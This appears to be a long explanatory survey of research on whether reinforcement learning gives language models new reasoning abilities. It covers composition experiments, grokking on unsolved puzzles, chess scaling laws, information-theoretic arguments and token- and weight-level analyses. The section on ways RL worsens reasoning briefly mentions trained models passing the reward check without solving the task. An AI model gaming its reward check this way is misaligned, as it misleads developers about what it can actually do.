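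The definition needs a sampling budget because no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny one. If a model fails a problem n times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of success per attempt is about 3/n. That limit is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.29% after 1,024. A claim that reinforcement learning created an ability, such as the one in *ProRL*, therefore holds only for a stated budget.

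A large jump in a score is not enough to show that training created a new ability either. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. The ideal policy gives the right answer 2.2% of the time for β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time for β = 0.05. Halving β makes a very rare answer dominant, although training has only reweighted answers the base model could already give. Real training would also have to sample the right answer before it could reinforce it.

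The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on problems the model can sometimes solve may therefore change its answers to problems it has never solved. Li and Liu expect reinforcement learning to create new abilities mainly where developers combine rewards with search, tools, feedback on intermediate steps or new information. Most of the experiments below use a simpler method, learning from easier problems.

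### Combining skills the model already has

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that knows two functions can learn through RL to apply one after the other. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing vowels or repeating each character, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions, collected its correct worked answers for single functions, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed, so that it would have to remember what each function did.

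The team then ran RL on problems with hidden definitions, rewarding only a correct final string. They tested the model on combinations of functions that had not appeared in the RL problems. RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% for pairs and near zero for deeper combinations. When the RL problems included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to about 15% on four, even though the model had never trained on more than two.

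Supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs did not have this effect. Several rounds of rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own correct answers, raised accuracy on three nested functions by less than one point. This is surprising because such imitation has the form of a simple policy gradient. But RL also made wrong answers less likely, and it sampled new answers at every step instead of once per round. Either difference could explain the gap.

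With more attempts per problem, the RL-trained model's lead shrank on problems with one or two functions, as Yue and colleagues had found on public tests. On problems with five nested functions, the lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed such gains because they trained and tested on problems the base model could already solve given many attempts. Their result meets the definition of creation for a budget of about a thousand attempts.

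A second language model classified the answers to problems with three functions. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and more than a third misread it. Afterwards, no answer ignored it, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

These errors also suggest a less impressive explanation. The first stage of training used only prompts with one function, which may have taught the model to look for just one. Llama's pretraining data presumably included nested functions in ordinary code, so RL may have partly restored a behavior that the fine-tuning had suppressed. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide evidence less open to this doubt in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what was in its training data.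 After RL with a reward for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first, but its gains then levelled off, much as they had for Yuan's team.

RL on nested functions also improved performance on another task. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on the Countdown number game, which was not part of the RL training. A model trained on the basic operations of Countdown solved 17% of the problems with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model with the same RL on pairs but no earlier Countdown training failed completely.

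Training a model on separate skills seems to do little to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills, often to above 69%, but that models mostly failed when a problem needed two of those skills together. By contrast, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

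*Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of calculations in a finite number system and found a less favourable result than Yuan's team did. If the model had first imitated solutions to two-part problems, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part. The two results may be compatible, because Yuan's starting model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so RL had complete solutions to reward from the beginning.

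### Sudden learning on unsolved problems

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied the harder case, in which the model never succeeds at the start. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a small programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in the pretraining data. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

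RL that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress, because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails. The researchers therefore began by rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Starting from this warmed-up model, they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after a long period with little visible progress.

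The jump could happen without a sudden insight, because each success makes later successes more frequent, which speeds up learning. Each training step sampled 768 programs. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct program turns up about once in 13 steps, while at one in 100, about eight turn up per step.

This is some of the strongest evidence that RL can create an ability. The starting model failed in all 12,800 attempts, while the trained model solved the whole family of problems without having seen a worked solution. However, training required a reward that gave more information than whether an answer was right or wrong. Such a reward is easy to provide for programs but much harder to provide for most mathematics.

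The method also failed on a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND, where the same warm-up slightly raised the share of test cases passed, but no program passed them all. The choice of practice material mattered too. In another experiment, the model trained on basic puzzles, then on one of two similarly difficult intermediate families, and finally on HAS. Practice on matching patterns led to near-complete success, but practice on reading colours as binary numbers did not, presumably because it taught skills that HAS doesn't need.

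Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. After RL on six kinds of simulation, each with one complication, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before. They attribute the contrast with *OMEGA* to the nature of programming, where joining two pieces of code often combines two skills. On problems that needed a different approach, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly, the trained model still solved almost none.

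### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues used chess to control the whole training process. They built models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and pretrained them on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess, with each move written as four tokens. The training data contained no ordinary language. The team removed every game that included a position from the puzzles used later.

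The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on 33,000 puzzles with artificial reasoning traces. They made each trace by having a pretrained model continue the game several times from the puzzle's position, merging the continuations into a tree, and writing out the tree branch by branch, followed by the solution. A trace therefore resembles the thinking of a player who tries several lines before choosing a move. Finally, the team trained the models with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if a model found every move of the solution.

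The team ran RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from different points in pretraining. RL raised pass@1 throughout. In the smallest model, pass@16 rose quickly at first and then slowly. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining often raised it more than additional RL did.

RL's effect on individual moves was more complicated than the simple sharpening that a flat pass@16 suggests. A chess position has few legal moves, so the researchers could estimate the probability of each one by averaging over 128 reasoning traces. They then classified positions by how RL had changed the probability of the correct move.

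| Effect of RL | Definition | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The correct move was already among the top three and became more likely | Easy puzzles |
| Tail discovery | The correct move rose from below 5% into the top three | Hard puzzles |
| Wrong-mode amplification | The correct move stayed outside the top three while a favoured wrong move became more likely | Hard puzzles |

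On hard puzzles, RL thus made some correct moves more likely and others even less likely, which helps explain why pass@16 barely changed. The team also tested whether raising all the pre-RL probabilities to a single power, as in power sampling, would reproduce the effect of RL. The fit was only moderate, and the best exponent varied considerably between positions.

A 5% threshold is too high to show that reinforcement learning created an ability, because a model that gives a move a 4% chance will find it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But a puzzle may need several such moves, and the chance of finding three in a row would be one in 15,625. Raising the probability of each move could make a practically unreachable solution reachable, although the flat pass@16 suggests that such gains were rare or that losses elsewhere cancelled them out.

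The reasoning traces improved too. In two runs that the team examined closely, the models considered more candidate moves and proposed better ones, but they didn't look further ahead. They still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

### How pretraining affects the return on reinforcement learning

The chess models also provided a law that links pretraining to results after RL. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in games it has not seen. For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, Shen and colleagues found that

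pass@1 after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the computation spent on RL, and C_ref is a reference amount of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation. For instance, if f is 40% and g is 5 points, a run with a tenth of the reference computation should score 35%.

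Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after RL (a rank correlation of −0.99 at the reference amount of RL). The gain from each tenfold increase in RL was larger for models that had trained on more games (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of T), and slightly larger for bigger models. More pretraining therefore improved the score at a given amount of RL and increased the gain from further RL.

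The best share of computation for RL grew with the total compute budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. With a small budget, a weak starting model limited RL, so computation was better used for pretraining. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less. The fitted law gives a best share of about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million, each at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice. These shares are for pass@1, and the best split for pass@16 would give more computation to pretraining.

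The law's straight line approximates the early part of an S-shaped curve, so it must fail as scores approach their ceiling. To test the pattern outside chess, the team saved 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model during pretraining on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly about mathematics. After RL on about 25,000 problems, versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher, and those pretrained for longer improved faster. The exact shares are unlikely to apply to commercial models, since chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and allows perfect checking.

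### Three starting positions

In these experiments, the same kind of training has quite different effects on different starting models. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore argues that we must describe the base model before we can say whether RL creates abilities. Qu proposes taking two measurements before RL begins. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out its least reliable step when each step is given to it separately. Together, the two measurements define three regimes.

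| Regime | Complete solutions | Individual steps | Expected effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Large gains on the first attempt, small gains over many attempts |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never seen | Reliable | Gains for any number of attempts if some complete solution earns a reward, otherwise none |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never seen | Missing or unreliable | Little or nothing until other training supplies the missing steps |

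A model might also solve the whole task but fail on its supposed parts. Qu takes this as a sign that the list of parts is wrong, or that the model memorised the answer or found a shortcut.

To test the scheme, Qu trained three small models on two operations. F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The RL problems required two to four operations in a row, including both F and G. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 150 new problems before and after the same RL training, averaged over three runs.

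| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.5% → 39.9% | 0.1% → 23.4% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

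The models trained on F and G performed both operations almost perfectly, but none of them solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. RL did not improve the two Qwen models, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A hundred worked examples combining the two operations gave Qwen3-1.7B a success rate of 6.4%. RL then raised its pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%, so it could solve problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts before RL.

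Gemma's training records explain why it seems to be an exception. Before RL, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough for RL to work. At that rate, a 150-problem test has about a 64% chance of containing no problem Gemma could solve, so its score of zero before RL was a poor guide to what RL could do with it.

The models trained on F and then on 300 combinations are harder to fit into the scheme. They used G correctly in some complete solutions but almost never when asked to perform G alone, so testing steps in isolation can miss a skill. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not yet show primitive coverage predicting anything that full-solution support doesn't already predict. For ordinary mathematics, where nobody has a definitive list of the necessary steps, Qu suggests giving a model the first part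 of a correct solution and measuring how much more often it then solves the problem.

### Making the first success possible

One way around the barrier is to train on problems just beyond what the model can reliably do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed between two and ten arithmetic operations. They counted an answer only if every step was correct, to exclude lucky guesses. On problems of the familiar length, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, pass@128 rose both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42%. They call the 11-to-14 range the edge of competence and recommend training on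 problems that a model fails at first but solves within many attempts.

The same researchers varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting for the word problems, using only the simplest examples from that setting. When these examples made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, RL could not teach the model to solve problems in that setting. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. RL evidently requires the model to have seen some relevant examples in pretraining, but a small share may be enough.

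Developers can also supply that material in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that usually continues next-token prediction on more selective text, such as worked reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that used text from problems the model was only beginning to solve. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Qu cites a similar result by Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in which a model that had stopped improving under RL improved well with RL after further pretraining on text rich in habits such as checking and backtracking.

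Kang and colleagues (2025), also cited by Qu, found that models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes performed worse after identical RL than models that had started with lower scores. The share of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts was a much better predictor of its performance after RL, which makes sense if RL depends on rare successes.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by when the first correct answer appeared. They picked ten problems the model had barely solved and ten it had not solved, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them. They then ran RL on a range of problems suited to the model's current level. They repeated this cycle three times with each of five models and tested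 the models on two AIME exams and MATH500.

On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. But the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded. These counts are uncertain because they don't fully match the paper's percentages for any of the five models.

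The low starting scores are a greater concern. Cai's team measured 17.7% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. In Cai's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, although a much smaller and older distilled model had solved 28.7% in Hochlehnert's tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer or put it in the right form. Training also used the teacher's solutions, so RL alone did not produce the improvement.

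Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to models taken from partway through pretraining. This substantially improved reasoning even in models from fairly early stages, and it raised success both on the first attempt and over many attempts. When they fine-tuned the models before RL, as developers usually do, RL mostly sharpened their answers. Shen and colleagues found that starting RL too early brought only limited gains in chess, but they had first fine-tuned every model on reasoning traces, so their flat pass@16 may be partly due to the fine-tuning.

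## How much of a reasoning model comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement

Even when RL gives a language model a new ability, it builds on what the model has already learned by imitation. In July 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that imitation, in which he includes both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, is still the main source of the leading models' abilities. He calls it absurd to think that RL contributes nothing important in practice, but he thinks imitation contributes far more.

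### Byrnes's evidence

Byrnes points first to the chains of thought that models write. A model that imitates human text will reason in readable language. RL usually rewards only the answer, so the reasoning should drift towards whatever text works best, whether or not people can read it. The leading models' chains of thought can be odd, but they are far from the random-looking tokens Byrnes would expect if RL had rebuilt their reasoning.

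Readable text is weak evidence, however. Ordinary language may be an efficient way to reason, and a model can learn to choose its next step better while still using familiar words. Some developers also reward readability, as DeepSeek did for R1. Byrnes accepts that RL can teach a model some new methods while its text stays readable, but he doubts that the text would stay readable if RL transformed the model completely. He compares such a change to a teenager becoming a research mathematician and writing notes that her younger self couldn't understand.

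Byrnes also notes that AI companies still pay for text for models to imitate, especially experts' written reasoning. This suggests that imitation remains useful, though he could not separate this spending from what companies spend on RL environments. He cites experiments by Yue, by Karan and Du, and by Gan and Isola in which models without RL came close to RL-trained ones, but warns that the experiments used open models and are now out of date.

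### Information per attempt

Byrnes's other main argument concerns information. If a model solves a problem with probability p, finding out whether an attempt succeeded provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, the verdict is almost always "wrong", as one would expect, so it carries only 0.08 bits. The last column of the table assumes that each attempt takes 10,000 tokens.

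| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens written per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 55 million |

The figure of 10,000 tokens is Toby Ord's rough estimate for early reasoning models. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. He estimates that RL provides less than 0.0001 bits per token on long chains of thought, and less than a millionth of a bit per token for agents that write a million tokens per task. Based on estimates like these, Byrnes suggests that RL might supply only 0.01% of the information in training even if it used half the computation.

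Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Bits per sample* adds that RL is especially slow early on. If every tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of computation, a model that starts with a very low rate spends most of its training at rates so low that each attempt provides almost no information.

Ord himself gives reasons to treat these figures with caution. A model may not absorb all the information in text, and much of it has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A reward for partial success can also carry more than one bit. For example, Clay and colleagues tried to use RL to teach models a line from a film. When they rewarded only the complete line, RL worked on a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time but failed on a smaller model that did so about 0.5% of the time. When they rewarded getting closer to the line, RL could teach it even if the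 starting probability was negligible.

### Bits of selection

Byrnes also compares the two kinds of training by how much each raises the chance of success. Raising it from p₀ to p₁ counts as log₂(p₁ / p₀) "bits of selection". In an example with made-up numbers, imitation raises the chance from about one in 10¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%:

imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

RL: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

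By this measure, imitation does nearly all the work, although the model is of little use until RL has done its part.

The measure is biased towards whatever training comes first. Once a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, it can gain only 10 more bits, even by imitating perfect solutions. The 322 bits also include learning to spell and write sentences, which few people would call reasoning.

RL contributes more bits when the base model succeeds less often. In Byrnes's 20-step objection to *ProRL*, RL would contribute about 65 bits. He replies that problems with more steps need longer answers, which a program choosing tokens at random would be even less likely to write, so imitation would contribute more bits too.

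### How a few bits can matter

One reply to Byrnes is that some bits matter much more than others. A goal or a general method of reasoning may take few bits to specify, like the habit of checking each line. A working RL program fits in about 500 lines of code. By contrast, knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for has no effect on how a model reasons or what it tries to achieve. Byrnes accepts this but points out that pretraining teaches more than facts. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, which already resembles pursuing a goal.

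Beren Millidge addresses the same puzzle in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which Byrnes recommends as a complement to his own argument. RL can bring large gains in as few as ten training steps, which is hard to explain if only the amount of information in the training signal matters. Millidge argues that the reward carries little information but all of it concerns success, while most of the information in text is irrelevant to the task and acts as noise.

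In the GRPO example with two right answers out of eight, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose a stock phrase appears in one right answer and three wrong ones. Those advantages sum to zero, so training does not, on balance, make the phrase more or less common. A habit of checking that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer gets a total of about +2.9. Imitating only the right answers would reinforce both the phrase and the habit.

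Millidge agrees that RL cannot teach something that takes a lot of information to learn, such as a language. RL needs a base model that is already close to the desired behaviour, and he thinks this is why mid-training has become so important. If he is right, RL should also improve the rewarded tasks much more than others. Ord also suspects that RL produces deep but narrow abilities. The evidence is mixed, since RL on mathematics has also improved programming and other skills in some models.

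Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They trained only a few numbers, which set how far to shift the model's original weights along fixed directions. Training 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 reached only 83%.

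Thirteen numbers cannot store much new mathematics, so most of this gain must come from knowledge the model already had. Some of it may also come from a low starting score, since another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six tests, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were trained.

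### Why developers spend so much on reinforcement learning

Another objection is based on how developers divide computation between pretraining and RL. Byrnes cites a guess that RL takes about 20% of training computation and says the share could be over half. A sensible developer would move computation from RL to pretraining if the last unit used for RL improved the model less than an extra unit of pretraining would. Heavy use of RL therefore suggests that it improves the model about as much as pretraining does at the margin.

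Byrnes answers that companies pay for RL because it improves the abilities they want and they have no cheaper way to get the same improvement. Imitating another model's reasoning takes less computation, but it requires a model that can already do the task. Pretraining also has sharply diminishing returns, so a developer may get little from extending it even if it supplied most of the model's abilities. This fits the chess experiments in the previous section, where the best share of the budget for RL grew with the total budget.

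RL may have steeply diminishing returns too. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times more RL computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Another version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, gives the data behind the estimate: AIME scores rose from about 26% to 88% as OpenAI increased RL computation 10,000-fold. The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

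### Knowing when to use a reasoning move

Measurements inside models offer a more direct test of what RL adds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce RL's effect by steering the base model. They used a reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its chains of thought into 5–15 categories, meant to capture moves such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that encouraged the same move.

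The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the two models disagreed on the next token, the program used the reasoning model's activity to pick a category and steered the base model toward it. The table shows the results on MATH500, where "gap recovered" is the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that steering closed. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of RL-trained models.

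| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

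On three mathematics tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models and 11% for models trained by imitation. It affected only 5–12% of tokens in the RL comparisons. When Venhoff and colleagues picked categories at random for two of the RL-trained models, recovery fell from about 77% to 20–28%. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning techniques it already has, whereas imitating another model's reasoning can teach it new ones.

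This is good evidence for the small RL-trained models, but for the two larger ones, steering left 40–50% of the gap on MATH500 unexplained. The remainder could reflect new moves or imperfect steering. The steered model also relied on the RL-trained model to determine when to steer, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have reasoned as well alone. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, far shorter than many current chains of thought. QwQ-32B, the only model trained with both imitation and RL, gave results like those of the imitation-trained models. Many commercial models are also trained with both, so the findings for pure RL may not apply to them.

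### How many tokens change

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes RL as "sparse policy selection", in which training changes a few choices among tokens that were already likely under the base model. The team studied four pairs of models, each a base model and an RL-trained version of it. The base model generated solutions to MATH500 problems, and the team checked which token the RL-trained version would have preferred at each position. The two models' preferred tokens differed at about 1–4% of positions, usually where the base model was uncertain. At those positions, the RL-trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens.

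When the team replaced the base model's token at every disagreement, its accuracy matched the RL-trained model's exactly. Both models always chose their most likely token, so the replacements necessarily reproduced the RL-trained model's answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports a more informative test. The Qwen team sampled tokens at random from the models' probabilities and swapped them only where the two models' probabilities differed substantially. The table shows how many swaps brought Qwen2.5-32B up to the level of two RL-trained versions, and how many base-model tokens undid the gain.

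| Exam | RL version | Base model's score | RL-trained model's score | RL tokens needed to match it | Base tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | 8.2% | 25.5% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | 8.2% | 44.8% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | 5.3% | 12.7% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | 5.0% | 32.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% |

The stronger version, DAPO, needed more swaps. It also changed some choices the base model had been confident about, so RL does more than settle uncertain choices.

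A small share of tokens can still add up to a large change. In the first row, the swaps averaged 38 tokens per answer. If the base model gave each of those tokens a one-in-three chance, it would make all 38 choices about once in 10¹⁸ answers. Other choices could also lead to a correct answer, but the base model may almost never produce a particular sequence even when every step in it is plausible.

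Akgül and colleagues also tried to get RL's gains more cheaply. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples 20 answers to each of 150 problems in a single round and keeps 50 problems that the base model solved in some attempts but not others. It then trains a small add-on to favour the choices made in right answers and avoid those made in wrong ones, at positions where the base model was uncertain. Training cost $4–25 per model, compared with estimates of up to $103,000 for the RL runs, and average scores were often similar to or better than those of the RL-trained models.

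The method skips RL's repeated rounds of sampling, but it still learns from rewards for the model's own answers and computes the same advantages as GRPO. Learning from both right and wrong answers raised a small Qwen model from 29.8% to 50.2% on MATH500, compared with 39.8% when it learned only from right ones. The comparison with full RL is doubtful, however, because Akgül and colleagues measured 64.6% on MATH500 for ORZ-32B, while Venhoff and colleagues measured 95.8%. The test settings behind the lower score may have hidden much of what RL had achieved.

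### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. RL left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The models in this research are mostly small, and R1-Zero is the main exception.

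Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) repeated the measurement on other models, using a test that better accounts for how computers store weights. They found that 36–92% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest RL figures came from the long *ProRL* runs, which suggests that longer training on more varied tasks changes more of the network.

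Part of this pattern comes from rounding. Models often store weights in a format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a smaller change may be rounded away. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They still found that RL runs from the same base model tended to change the same parts of the network, even with different data and algorithms.

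A single reward adjusts the probability of every token in an answer, so RL's share of the weight changes need not be as small as its share of the information, about 0.01%, as Byrnes had suggested it might be. The measurements don't establish RL's share either, because they count changed weights without comparing the size of the changes. The number of changed weights also doesn't measure how much a model has learned. The 13 numbers in Morris's experiment shifted many weights at once, and supervised fine-tuning often changes nearly all the weights while making a model worse at some tasks.

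### What "mostly" can mean

If "mostly" refers to information, Byrnes is almost certainly right, because right-or-wrong rewards carry far too little information to supply the language, facts and concepts a model uses.

If it refers to the basic moves of reasoning, the evidence supports him for small open models trained briefly on mathematics. Most of their gains seem to come from learning when to use moves they already had. The evidence is weaker for larger models, and the artificial tasks in the previous section show that RL can also teach a model to combine familiar steps in ways it almost never did before. Nobody has published similar measurements for the leading models of late 2026.

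If the question is about performance, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would lose 62 of its 78 percentage points on the 2024 AIME without RL. It would lose practically all of them without pretraining, because RL would almost never find a correct answer to reward. The two losses add up to far more than the final score because each kind of training depends on the other.

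The division also depends on whether imitating an RL-trained model counts as imitation or RL. When one company trains a model on another's chains of thought, the method is imitation, but RL may have produced the skill being copied. Byrnes counts such training as RL.

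## Ways reinforcement learning makes reasoning worse

RL can raise a model's first-attempt score and still damage its reasoning. The trained model may lose solutions it used to find, guess when it should abstain, pass the reward check without solving the task, or forget other skills.

### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions given enough attempts, so RL seems to remove some solutions. The policy gradient helps explain how. Averaged over the model's samples, its simplest form changes each answer's parameter by

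step size × probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

The model samples common answers more often, so training reinforces a common correct answer more than a rare one. Suppose a problem has a common correct solution, a rare correct solution and one wrong answer, and the step size is 0.5. The table shows the effect of one average update.

| | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answer |
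|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training, before the update | 20.0% | 1.00% | 79.0% |
| Early in training, after the update | 22.7% | 1.05% | 76.2% |
| Late in training, before the update | 90.0% | 2.00% | 8.0% |
| Late in training, after the update | 90.6% | 1.94% | 7.5% |

Early in training, both correct solutions gain probability from the wrong answer. Later, the wrong answer has little probability left to lose, so the common solution's gains come partly from the rare one.

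Small groups of samples add to the problem. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model without containing the rare solution. If μ is the chance of any correct answer, τ the chance of the rare one and N the group size, the probability is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term covers all groups without the rare solution. The other two subtract groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from them. With μ = 21% and τ = 1%, the result is 32% for groups of 2, 77% for groups of 8, 83% for groups of 16 and 28% for groups of 128. The common group sizes of 8 and 16 are among the worst in this example. For Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@256 on six mathematics tests was 75.0% after training with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. Pass@1 rose steadily with group size, from 36.2%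 to 39.2%.

Reinforcement learning can lower pass@k because different problems share the model's parameters. Training on one problem can make a method rarer, and that method may be the only one that works on another problem. Pass@k on the first problem does not fall as long as another method still solves it. On a hard problem, most groups of sampled answers contain no correct one, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce while updates from other problems keep changing the model. GRPO can also strengthen wrong answers, as it did with some chess moves.

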